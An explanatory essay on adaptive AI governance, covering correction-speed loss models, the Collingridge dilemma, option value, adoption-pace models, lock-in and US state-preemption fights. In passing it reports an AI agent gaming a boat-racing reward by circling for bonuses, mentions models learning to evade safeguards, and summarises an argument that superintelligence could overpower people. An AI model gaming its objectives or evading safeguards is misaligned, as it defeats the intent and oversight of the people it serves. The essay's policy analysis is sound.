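# Adaptive AI governance: designing decision procedures that can correct early mistakes

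## What it means for the process to matter more than the first decision

Adaptive AI governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which the people who write a rule also set up an adaptive procedure, which fixes in advance who will review the rule, when, on what evidence, and how it will then change. Its supporters focus on this procedure because they think lawmakers know too little about what AI systems will be able to do in a few years to get every rule right today. Medicines regulators, environmental agencies and the parties to several treaties have used such procedures for decades. Some writers on AI policy now argue that the procedure matters more than the first rule. Critics answer that a rule designed to change may be too weak or too vague to bind anyone.

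California's SB 1047 shows what the supporters worry about. The bill, which the state legislature passed in the summer of 2024, would have placed duties on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, ask what would have happened if it had become law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then among the best reasoning models. It had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. The total cost was higher, since that figure leaves out earlier experiments. Even so, a threshold that made sense in summer would have missed a leading model by winter. To change it, the legislature would have had to pass another bill, which takes many months and may fail.

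SB 1047's threshold would have become wrong over time, but other rules are wrong from the start. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure. In both cases, the damage depends on how bad the rule is and how long it stays in force.

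### A model of the loss

Four quantities determine the expected damage from a first rule:

L = p(cT + I)

L is the expected loss, and p is the chance that the first rule is wrong. c is the loss per month while a wrong rule stands. T is the time to correction, in months, from the moment the rule is wrong until its replacement takes effect. I is the harm that correction cannot undo.

Suppose that I is zero, c is 10 (millions of dollars, say), p is 0.6 and T is 36. The expected loss is 0.6 × 10 × 36 = 216. A legislature that could write a much better first rule, and so bring p down to 0.1, would cut the loss to 36. A legislature that kept its doubtful rule but cut T to 6 months would also arrive at 36. The two routes part as soon as some of the harm is beyond repair:

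| | p | T | L if I = 0 | L if I = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful first rule, slow correction | 0.6 | 36 | 216 | 396 |
| Doubtful first rule, fast correction | 0.6 | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Reliable first rule, slow correction | 0.1 | 36 | 36 | 66 |

The expression in brackets, cT + I, is the loss if the first rule is wrong, so it measures how much the first decision matters. When nothing irreparable is at stake, lowering p by a tenth saves 36 if T is 36 but only 6 if T is 6, so lawmakers have much less reason to agonise over the first version when T is short. In this sense, a procedure that shortens T can matter more than the first decision, although it cannot reduce I.

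Halving p, the chance that the first rule is wrong, always halves the loss, whereas halving T, the time it takes to correct the rule, halves only the part that builds up month by month. The case for putting process first therefore also depends on the claim that early in a technology's life nobody can reduce p much by thinking harder, while a legislature can reduce T by deciding now who will revise the rule and how. Reducing T takes work at several stages, since someone has to notice the error, someone with authority has to agree on a replacement, and the replacement has to take effect. If those stages last 18, 12 and 6 months, halving the second reduces T only from 36 months to 30.

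The formula also leaves out the harm from wrong revisions. Suppose each replacement has an even chance of being right. At six months a round, the expected wait for a right rule is twelve months, and the loss is 72 instead of 36. If only one replacement in six is right, the wait averages 36 months, and the fast procedure does no better than a slow one whose replacement is always right. Reviewers may also overturn a rule that was right. If they do so one time in five, and the mistake stands for six months, the expected loss rises by 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = 4.8. If it stands for three years, the increase is 28.8. Every change, good or bad, also places some burden on firms and officials.

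The European Union's plan to revise its main law on AI, the AI Act, is a current example. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026, in The Regulatory Review) describes how the European Commission announced the plan in autumn 2025, before the Act had fully come into force. Commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, and groups that had campaigned for the Act feared that it would lose hard-won protections. Someone who thinks the Act was wrong would see the Commission as shortening T, while someone who thinks it was right would see the Commission as making the error that the simple formula omits.

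### The pacing problem and the dilemma of control

SB 1047 would have run into what scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the laws that govern it. The pacing problem raises p, because a rule that fitted when it passed goes out of date, and it makes a long T more harmful. In the United States, T can be very long where only Congress can act, because few bills become law. Winter and Bullock count 27 that did in 2023.

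AI is likely to be hard to govern even by the standards of new technologies. Developers may not know what their own systems can do, and institutions have a poor record of predicting exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 percent a year.

Winter and Bullock also find little encouragement in earlier attempts to regulate ahead of events. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The same government left the early internet largely alone, which they think looks better in hindsight. Two cases that suit their argument prove little about how often early rules fail, and it is easy to find cases where governments acted too late. Parson notes in *Social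 Control of Technological Risks* that governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before starting to clean them up.

The British scholar David Collingridge gave this difficulty its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control but its effects are unknown, and later the effects are known but control is hard. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge also used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee smog, leaded petrol or the dependence of whole cities on driving. Decades later the effects were plain, but by then, in Collingridge's words, control had become "costly and slow". Control gets harder because other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing one means changing many. Parson adds that owners, workers and users acquire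 an interest in keeping things as they are.

Most people who tried to escape the dilemma tried to predict better, which Collingridge thought hopeless. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge believed decisions about a new technology are made under ignorance, meaning that the decision-maker cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. His remedy was to choose "corrigible" decisions, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can remove that damage quickly and at small expense. In terms of the loss model, Collingridge tried to reduce T and c instead of p.

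Collingridge treated choosing systems that are easy to control as equivalent to keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling explain what this meant in practice. An electricity system of many small units leaves more options open than one of a few very large plants, which take years to build and tie up capital in specialised infrastructure. When nobody knows what a remedy will cost, the option with low fixed costs is safer because less money is lost if it proves mistaken. Small units give up the economies of scale that large plants would have brought, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is generally expensive.

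Croy's main objection is that nobody can know how much to spend on flexibility early in a technology's development. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, or the cost of failing to monitor it. Future mistakes may be rare or trivial, in which case money spent on correcting them quickly is wasted. And when a problem is urgent, it can be more reasonable to commit to one path and give up some flexibility. Croy concludes that the case for corrigible decisions requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge's own argument rules out. Croy would settle for making sure that at least some of the options under development are corrigible.

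The objection applies more strongly to technologies than to legal rules. Nobody can estimate what flexibility would cost in an unbuilt transport system, but people can estimate the cost of running a review. Winter and Bullock estimate that one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The benefit remains unknown because it depends on p and c. Croy is right that a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of both before deciding how much to spend on correction.

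Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the extreme version of the dilemma is refuted, because industrial democracies did bring many risks under control. They did best where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion, and where engineers could build caution into the whole system, as in civil aviation. They struggled where the mechanism of harm was newly discovered, where the danger depended on how people chose to use the technology, and where a single name covered a loose collection of capabilities. Parson lists artificial intelligence in this last group. Even the successes often consisted of controls that arrived late and then caught up, which Parson counts as success only where natural systems could tolerate the delay.

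For the hard cases, Parson recommends acting earlier and on weaker knowledge, if necessary with more control than later proves justified. Regulators must then be able to tighten, loosen or reshape those controls. An adaptive procedure can therefore start with a strict rule or a light one.

### Popper and von Neumann

Collingridge took his view of error from the philosopher Karl Popper, who had applied it to politics in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains his argument that nobody can predict the course of society, because it depends partly on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. A plan to rebuild society as a whole therefore rests on forecasts that no one can make.

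Popper's alternative was piecemeal social engineering. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes his description of the piecemeal reformer, who makes small adjustments, compares the expected results with the actual ones, and knows that "we can learn only from our mistakes". The comparison matters as much as the small steps, because a reformer who changes little but never checks the results is no more likely to notice an error than one who changes everything.

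Ten years later, the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reached a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. In *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the industrial revolution had been tolerable because it always had more room to spread, and that this room had run out because nuclear weapons and climate control would have global effects. He rejected sweeping solutions, such as banning the dangerous technologies or abolishing war, and was left with "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

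Popper and Collingridge expected wrong decisions, so they would not have promised the "correct decisions" in the title of Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. But Watney points out that von Neumann also expected most first guesses about the necessary political forms to be wrong. Watney reads the decades that followed as a partial vindication. Governments built the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the hotline between Moscow and Washington one piece at a time. They also took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation. On at least two occasions, avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer, so the outcome was partly luck.

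### Three current versions for AI

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, published their essay *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty* in April 2026. They use "optionality" to mean the range of responses still open to a government when it has to decide. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years; that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain; that a technology with such military uses will eventually need some government oversight; and that the capacity to oversee it well takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and start building that capacity immediately.

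Much of what they propose concerns information and people: reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at AI companies, and faster hiring of technical staff. They also want agencies rather than statutes to define which models a law covers. "Radical" refers to the effort they want from governments. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a measure with only a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome of so large a transition would be worth the money. That calculation holds only if the measures do no harm. In a shorter version of the argument written for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) concedes that a government with new tools may start looking for reasons to use them, and offers no guarantee that it won't.

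Writing in July 2026, Watney, who leads public policy work at the funder Coefficient Giving, quotes Winter and Bullock with approval. Both pieces call for stronger institutions, but Watney puts more weight on how those institutions then make decisions, learn from the results, and decide again. In AI safety research, for example, most researchers two or three years ago wanted developers to include safety research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can teach a model how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring the earlier practice would already need changing.

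Watney expects long quiet periods broken by bursts of legislation after shocks such as the September 2001 attacks, and wants tested proposals ready for those moments. Having them ready could shorten T, the time until a mistake is corrected, even when nobody can schedule the correction. Watney also separates disagreements about what AI will do, where evidence can change minds, from conflicts of values. Conflicts of values have to go through democratic politics, and a review procedure will not resolve them by collecting more data.

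Mayer-Schönberger, who teaches internet governance at Oxford, and Gasser, who teaches public policy in Munich, come closest to claiming outright that the process matters more than the first decision. They argue that a society gets more than one chance to regulate AI. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers that exploded. In their view, AI regulators may also be worrying about the wrong thing, so they should gather evidence and make adjustments throughout the life of a rule, and keep improving how they learn.

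These writers agree that regulation is hard to change and differ mainly in what they infer from this. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes tend to persist and that changing course after an early commitment is hard, so they plan around a long T by holding back on substantive rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser observe that rules outlive the evidence for them because consensus is hard to win and institutions prefer stability, so they want to shorten T by changing the institutions.

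None of these writers recommends simply waiting. Leaving AI unregulated is also a first decision. It may be wrong, and its harms add up each month. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Winter and Bullock argue that a government that starts building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable will finish too late. They also opposed a June 2025 proposal to bar American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which would have removed options without putting any federal rule in their place. The Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

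Varying the earlier numbers shows that the choice between the two strategies depends on how much harm a missing rule does. Suppose a government goes without a rule for 24 months, and that this is the wrong choice with probability 0.6. If a missing rule does as much harm as a bad one, 10 a month, the expected loss from waiting is 144. Writing a doubtful rule at once and correcting it within six months has an expected loss of only 36. But suppose the government uses the two years to build capacity, and its eventual rule has a 0.1 probability of being wrong and would take six months to correct. That rule adds an expected loss of 6, so waiting beats the early rule if a missing rule does less than about 2 a month in harm. Winter and Bullock have some reason to think the harm is that low, since they hold that new technologies have usually benefited society on balance. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's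 comparison with pollution implies that it can be high.

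## Separating decisions that can be undone from those that cannot

Fast correction does nothing about harm that is beyond repair, so a designer has to find the decisions that could cause such harm and spend most of the early effort on them. For each decision, the designer can ask who would have to act to undo it and what would remain afterwards. The answers differ widely for AI:

| Decision | What it takes to undo | What remains |
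|---|---|---|
| An agency chooses the form on which companies report tests | The agency issues a new form | A little wasted work |
| A company offers a model through its own servers | The company switches it off | Any misuse that has already happened |
| A legislature writes a compute threshold into a statute | The legislature passes another act | Money that firms have spent on complying |
| Congress bars states from enforcing AI laws | Congress repeals the bar, or it expires | Harm and lost experience from the years in between |
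| A company publishes a model's weights | Nobody can undo it | Every copy |

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.

Reversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear. It may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has different ecological features. Decisions can also become harder to reverse over time. A regulatory threshold is easy to change in its first month, but much harder once firms have hired staff and signed contracts around it.

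### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974) explained in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* why irreversible decisions deserve different treatment, as did Claude Henry in separate work that year. Someone who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it is permanent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it for good, which leaves out the option of waiting to find out what the forest is worth. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value".

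Suppose an irreversible step pays +100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3. Acting now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

which is positive, so an ordinary analysis would recommend going ahead. Now suppose that waiting one period lowers the good payoff to 90, but that people learn the truth in the meantime. They will take the step only if it is a good one, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63

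If they wait and learn nothing, they face the same gamble with a smaller prize:

0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 = 18

Waiting is worthwhile only if decision-makers might discover the truth during the delay, but the chance of that can be fairly low. If the chance is r, waiting is worth 18 + 45r, which exceeds 25 once r is above about 16 percent.

Economists have measured the gain in two ways. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait, here 63 − 18 = 45. The OECD compares waiting with the best immediate choice, which gives 63 − 25 = 38. The second measure is 7 lower because it includes the loss from the delay itself, so it is the one a designer needs when deciding whether to wait. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that Fisher's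 measure differs from the option value that financial economists use for investments, although Fisher had argued that the two were the same.

The advantage of waiting disappears if people can undo the step with little loss. Suppose they could reverse it as soon as harm appeared, limiting the loss to 20 instead of 150. Acting now would then be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than waiting.

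All of this assumes that nothing irreversible happens during the delay. The OECD warns that climate policy breaks this assumption, because postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but also allows irreversible warming. AI policy has the same difficulty, since delaying a law usually means letting the technology go ahead, and delaying the technology usually takes a law. Quasi-option value can therefore favor delaying either the law or the technology, depending on which is harder to undo. It may also be small. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value a forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

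### Slower or faster adoption

Economists who model the spread of AI disagree about the best pace mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, the damage is proportional to the technology's power, and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. They assume that each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Early adoption therefore adds risk without helping society learn. The best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

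Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration begins with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. Twenty years without a disaster lower the chance of one only to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption partly because it increases the damage a disaster would do. It also reduces the loss from waiting, since most of the benefit then lies far in the future. This second effect is especially strong in the 60-year case, because 3.8 percent is just below the model's 4 percent discount rate. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and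 the 40- and 60-year figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms come to light only through real use. In its two-period model, wider use in the first period makes people likelier to discover a harm before the second. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI proves harmful, damage of 3. Let the chance of harm be 35 percent, and count second-period payoffs at 90 percent. The expected payoff from one period of full use is then 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so without learning nobody should adopt. If adoption is reversible, one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and being able to continue only if it is safe adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which makes full adoption clearly worthwhile. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption again has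 a negative expected payoff, but a limited experiment is still worthwhile, and the best choice is about 46 percent of full scale.

A regulator may be able to get most of the information from a much smaller experiment. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator either permit release or first require a test on a limited group of users, then use the test results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. They find such tests valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. They prefer this approach to taxing expected harm, because developers tend to be more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. Their example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The number of users needed depends on the harm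 being tested for. A test on a few thousand users may reveal that a model gives dangerous advice, but not that it polarises a country.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both from using it and from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period and raise the cap as evidence comes in. A developer who goes more slowly than the cap keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives later. The cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the developer privately knows and for a wide range of developers' motives. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, which matters for a procedure meant to outlast the people who wrote it. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's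 scale and fully enforce the cap.

Developers left to themselves will probably move faster than any of these policies would allow. Acemoglu and Lensman attribute this to firms bearing only part of the damage. Competition makes developers move faster still. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two developers race to deploy artificial general intelligence. A planner acting for both would wait for a higher payoff before deploying, because the planner counts the cost of a catastrophe to both.

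Waiting can also be the wrong way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to install AI systems. In its model, a company that waits keeps its options open but gains no experience of its own, while one that runs a pilot spends money but makes a better decision later. Governments are in a similar position, which supports Winter and Bullock's advice to build capacity before regulating heavily.

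### How decisions become locked in

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of lock-in, a situation that is very hard or impossible to reverse. A developer can withhold the weights now and publish them next year, but after publishing them it cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so no later law can remove that model from every computer that holds it. Withholding weights has drawbacks too, since outside researchers learn less and control stays with a few firms.

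Rules lock in more slowly, as people arrange their affairs around them. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) describes how a new statute changes business models and creates compliance work, and the people who benefit from that work then defend the statute. A large market's rules can have this effect beyond its borders. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and people only later understood how the flame-retardant chemicals harmed health.

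Power can also become so concentrated that nobody can impose a correction. According to an article in Just Security, universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. Governments then depend on companies for the knowledge they need to regulate those companies. Law can make the concentration worse. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* gives the example of a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check that users are adults. Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, left the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

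Finally, a legislature can pass a law that bars other laws. Such a law directly prevents correction, because while it is in force, the people who notice a problem have no power to act on it.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The US House of Representatives put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Winter and Bullock opposed, into its 2025 budget bill. Senators led by Ted Cruz revised it to fit the Senate's rules, as Inside Privacy reported, and their version involved $500 million of broadband funds. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) describes a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened the moratorium. The compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, leaving nearly 100 state AI laws in force.

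The attempt to override state law, known in American law as preemption, then moved to the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House released a plan for a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws.

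None of these measures is a statute, yet states have weakened or dropped AI legislation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Utah's legislature dropped a bill on safety plans and incident reports after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

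Congress has meanwhile moved towards narrower proposals. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft in June 2026, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. As of early December 2026 Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

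These proposals differ greatly in how much they would lock in. The ten-year moratorium would have ruled out nearly every state response for longer than most people can forecast AI. A three-year freeze would at least end on its own, though Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A federal minimum removes the fewest options because it leaves states free to go further.

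Industry's case for a single rule is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The furniture rule provides a better argument for preemption, because if California's law becomes everyone's law, leaving states free does not produce fifty experiments. But a freeze stops states from finding out which rules work. People would still learn about AI during the freeze, but they would learn much less about regulating it, which makes waiting far less valuable.

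### Which is harder to undo, the law or the technology?

Dickinson and Frazier think early law is the greater danger. They say lawmakers marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate before they understand it, and the statute stays in force after the reasons for it are gone. Dickinson adds that agencies struggle to update their own rules because each change has to pass through so many procedures, and that large companies have the most influence over what the rules say. Both would rely mainly on the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case. A court can apply existing defamation law to a chatbot's false statement, or the law on defective products to a self-driving car, and each lawsuit brings out facts that no legislature could have foreseen.

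This approach suits visible, limited harms that leave someone able to sue. It does little about harm that no payment can repair. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may need targeted and temporary statutes. Recent experience suggests that AI statutes are less permanent than they fear. Colorado replaced its law within two years, and the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act before all of it applied. But both acted before an industry had developed around the rules, so neither case is evidence of how hard an established AI law would be to change.

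The opposite view is that some steps in AI allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this is true of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They say researchers can test a system safely only while it is too weak to overpower people, and methods that worked on the weak system may fail on the strong one. Nobody would be able to try again after such a failure, so they want an international halt. If they are right, Gans's argument for learning through use fails, because the first clear evidence of harm would be the catastrophe itself.

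Winter and Bullock respond to a related argument that extinction is an infinite loss and so outweighs any finite benefit. They accept the logic but doubt that it settles policy. Research would probably continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it, and powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be as "infinite" as the risks. This is a good reply to an argument that depends on infinity, but the argument from irreversibility also works with finite losses. In the worked example, waiting was better even though the worst outcome was only −150. The argument holds only if people use the delay to learn how to control such systems and the delay does not cause some other irreparable loss.

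Much then depends on whether weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones. If they do, regulators can learn from the early failures and tighten the rules in time. If they do not, revising the rules quickly is useless after the decisive step, so the procedure has to prevent that step until someone can show that it is safe. Nobody can recall published weights or reverse an extinction. For harms of that kind, a strict early law is the more reversible mistake, because a legislature can repeal it, even if repeal takes years and leaves damage behind. For most other uses of AI, the case for Dickinson and Frazier's patience is stronger.

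### The procedure as an early decision

One objection is that the review procedure is also an early decision, and its designers know as little when they make it as when they write the first rule. If they need a procedure to correct the rule, they seem to need another to correct that procedure, and so on without end.

Each extra layer saves less time than the one before, so the regress does little harm in practice. Suppose a review procedure corrects mistakes in 6 months if it is designed well and 36 months if it is designed badly, and the chance of a bad design is 30 percent. The expected time to correction is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 36 = 15 months. If adding a way to repair the procedure cuts the bad case to 18 months, the expected time falls to 9.6 months, and further layers could save at most another 3.6. This assumes that the people who run a bad procedure will let others repair it. If they can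 use the procedure to protect their own position, choosing it counts as an irreversible decision.

National constitutions offer some evidence, because most contain rules for their own amendment. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), studied constitutions written since 1789 and found that half were likely to last no more than about 19 years. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer. One likely reason is that people who cannot amend a constitution eventually replace it. A rigid procedure may therefore make change rarer and more drastic rather than prevent it.

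In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton later asked how much the formal rule determines the number of amendments. They found that how often a country had amended its previous constitution predicted amendments to the current one better than the difficulty of the rule did. This is only a correlation, and researchers disagree about how to measure a rule's difficulty. Constitutions also differ from technical regulations, which fewer people care about and which agencies can often change without a vote.

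With those reservations, the finding weakens the regress objection, because the exact wording of the first procedure seems to matter less than the objection requires. It also gives designers a reason for caution, since even a well-drafted power to revise rules may go unused. A regulator that has revised small rules every year is more likely to manage a large revision than one that has never tried.

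## Writing a first rule that can be corrected

People can correct a rule only once they notice that it has stopped working, and how soon they notice depends partly on how lawmakers wrote it. Most rules regulate a stand-in for what lawmakers care about, which lawyers call a proxy. For example, a legislator who worries about dangerous AI models cannot measure danger, so they write a rule about something measurable, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

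*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses an idea from AI safety research to explain how proxies fail. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to program. The system learned to drive in circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. A law can go wrong in the same way, because its purpose, its written text, and its effect once officials and courts apply it can all differ. Governance misspecification occurs when a rule fails because its proxy no longer tracks its purpose.

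The standard example, from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, is the rule "no vehicles in the park". Suppose its only purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes. The rule is then over-inclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If its purpose is instead to prevent loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can still carry speakers into the park. Both terms come from Frederick Schauer, also a legal philosopher. These faults differ from ambiguity, such as doubt about whether a bicycle is a vehicle, because a rule with no doubtful cases can still ban the wrong things. A rule that once fitted its purpose may also stop doing so, as when people start to bring electric wheelchairs and drones.

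### Home taping and the Rio

In the 1980s, digital recording let people copy a song, and then copy the copy, with almost no loss of quality. Record companies and recorder makers disagreed about whether home taping was legal. Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which let consumers copy music for private use. In return, companies that sold digital recorders had to pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes.

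The duties applied only to a "digital audio recording device", and O’Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, the judgment of a federal appeals court, worked through what that meant:

1. A digital audio recording device is a machine whose recording function is mainly for making digital copies of "digital musical recordings".
2. A digital musical recording is an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them.
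3. An object that contains computer programs does not count.

The record companies had sued Diamond over its Rio, a cassette-sized player that held about an hour of music as MP3 files. The Rio could take those files only from a personal computer. A computer's hard drive contains programs, so it is not a digital musical recording. The Rio therefore did not copy digital musical recordings, so it was not a digital audio recording device and the Act did not cover it.

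The trial court had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, since any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing the music through a computer. O'Scannlain replied that this might be true, but Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. According to Diamond, the exclusion of computers was part of a bargain between industries, and the computer industry would otherwise have fought the bill.

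Congress did bet on a single technology, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* criticizes it for doing, but if Diamond's account is right, a better forecast might not have produced a better definition, because the computer industry would still have opposed it. People also disagreed about the Act's purpose. The record companies wanted to stop serial copying, so to them the Act covered far too little. O'Scannlain thought its main purpose was to protect private copying, and the Rio served that purpose. Congress left the exclusion in place, and a later court applied it to hard drives in cars, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love With My Car and the Digital Audio Recording Device* describes.

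### Weapons in orbit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. In Article IV they promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the earth" or station them in space in any other manner. The Soviet Union was already testing a weapon that would make this wording hard to apply. TIME's *The Space Bomb* reported that American experts had tracked eleven test launches since September 1966.

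An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and then falls towards its target. The new Soviet system put its payload into an orbit only about 100 miles up, then fired a rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. It could avoid the main American warning radars because it flew so low and might arrive from the south. Nobody could tell where it would land until about three minutes before impact. The trade-off was a smaller warhead and worse accuracy.

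McNamara revealed the tests at a news conference that November (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). He said they did not violate the treaty, because the Soviet Union had only agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit". Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, objected the next day that Article IV does not contain the word "full". In his view, an object is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, even if someone brings it down early. The tests apparently carried no warheads, so they were lawful on either reading. The two men disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would violate the treaty by launching the system armed.

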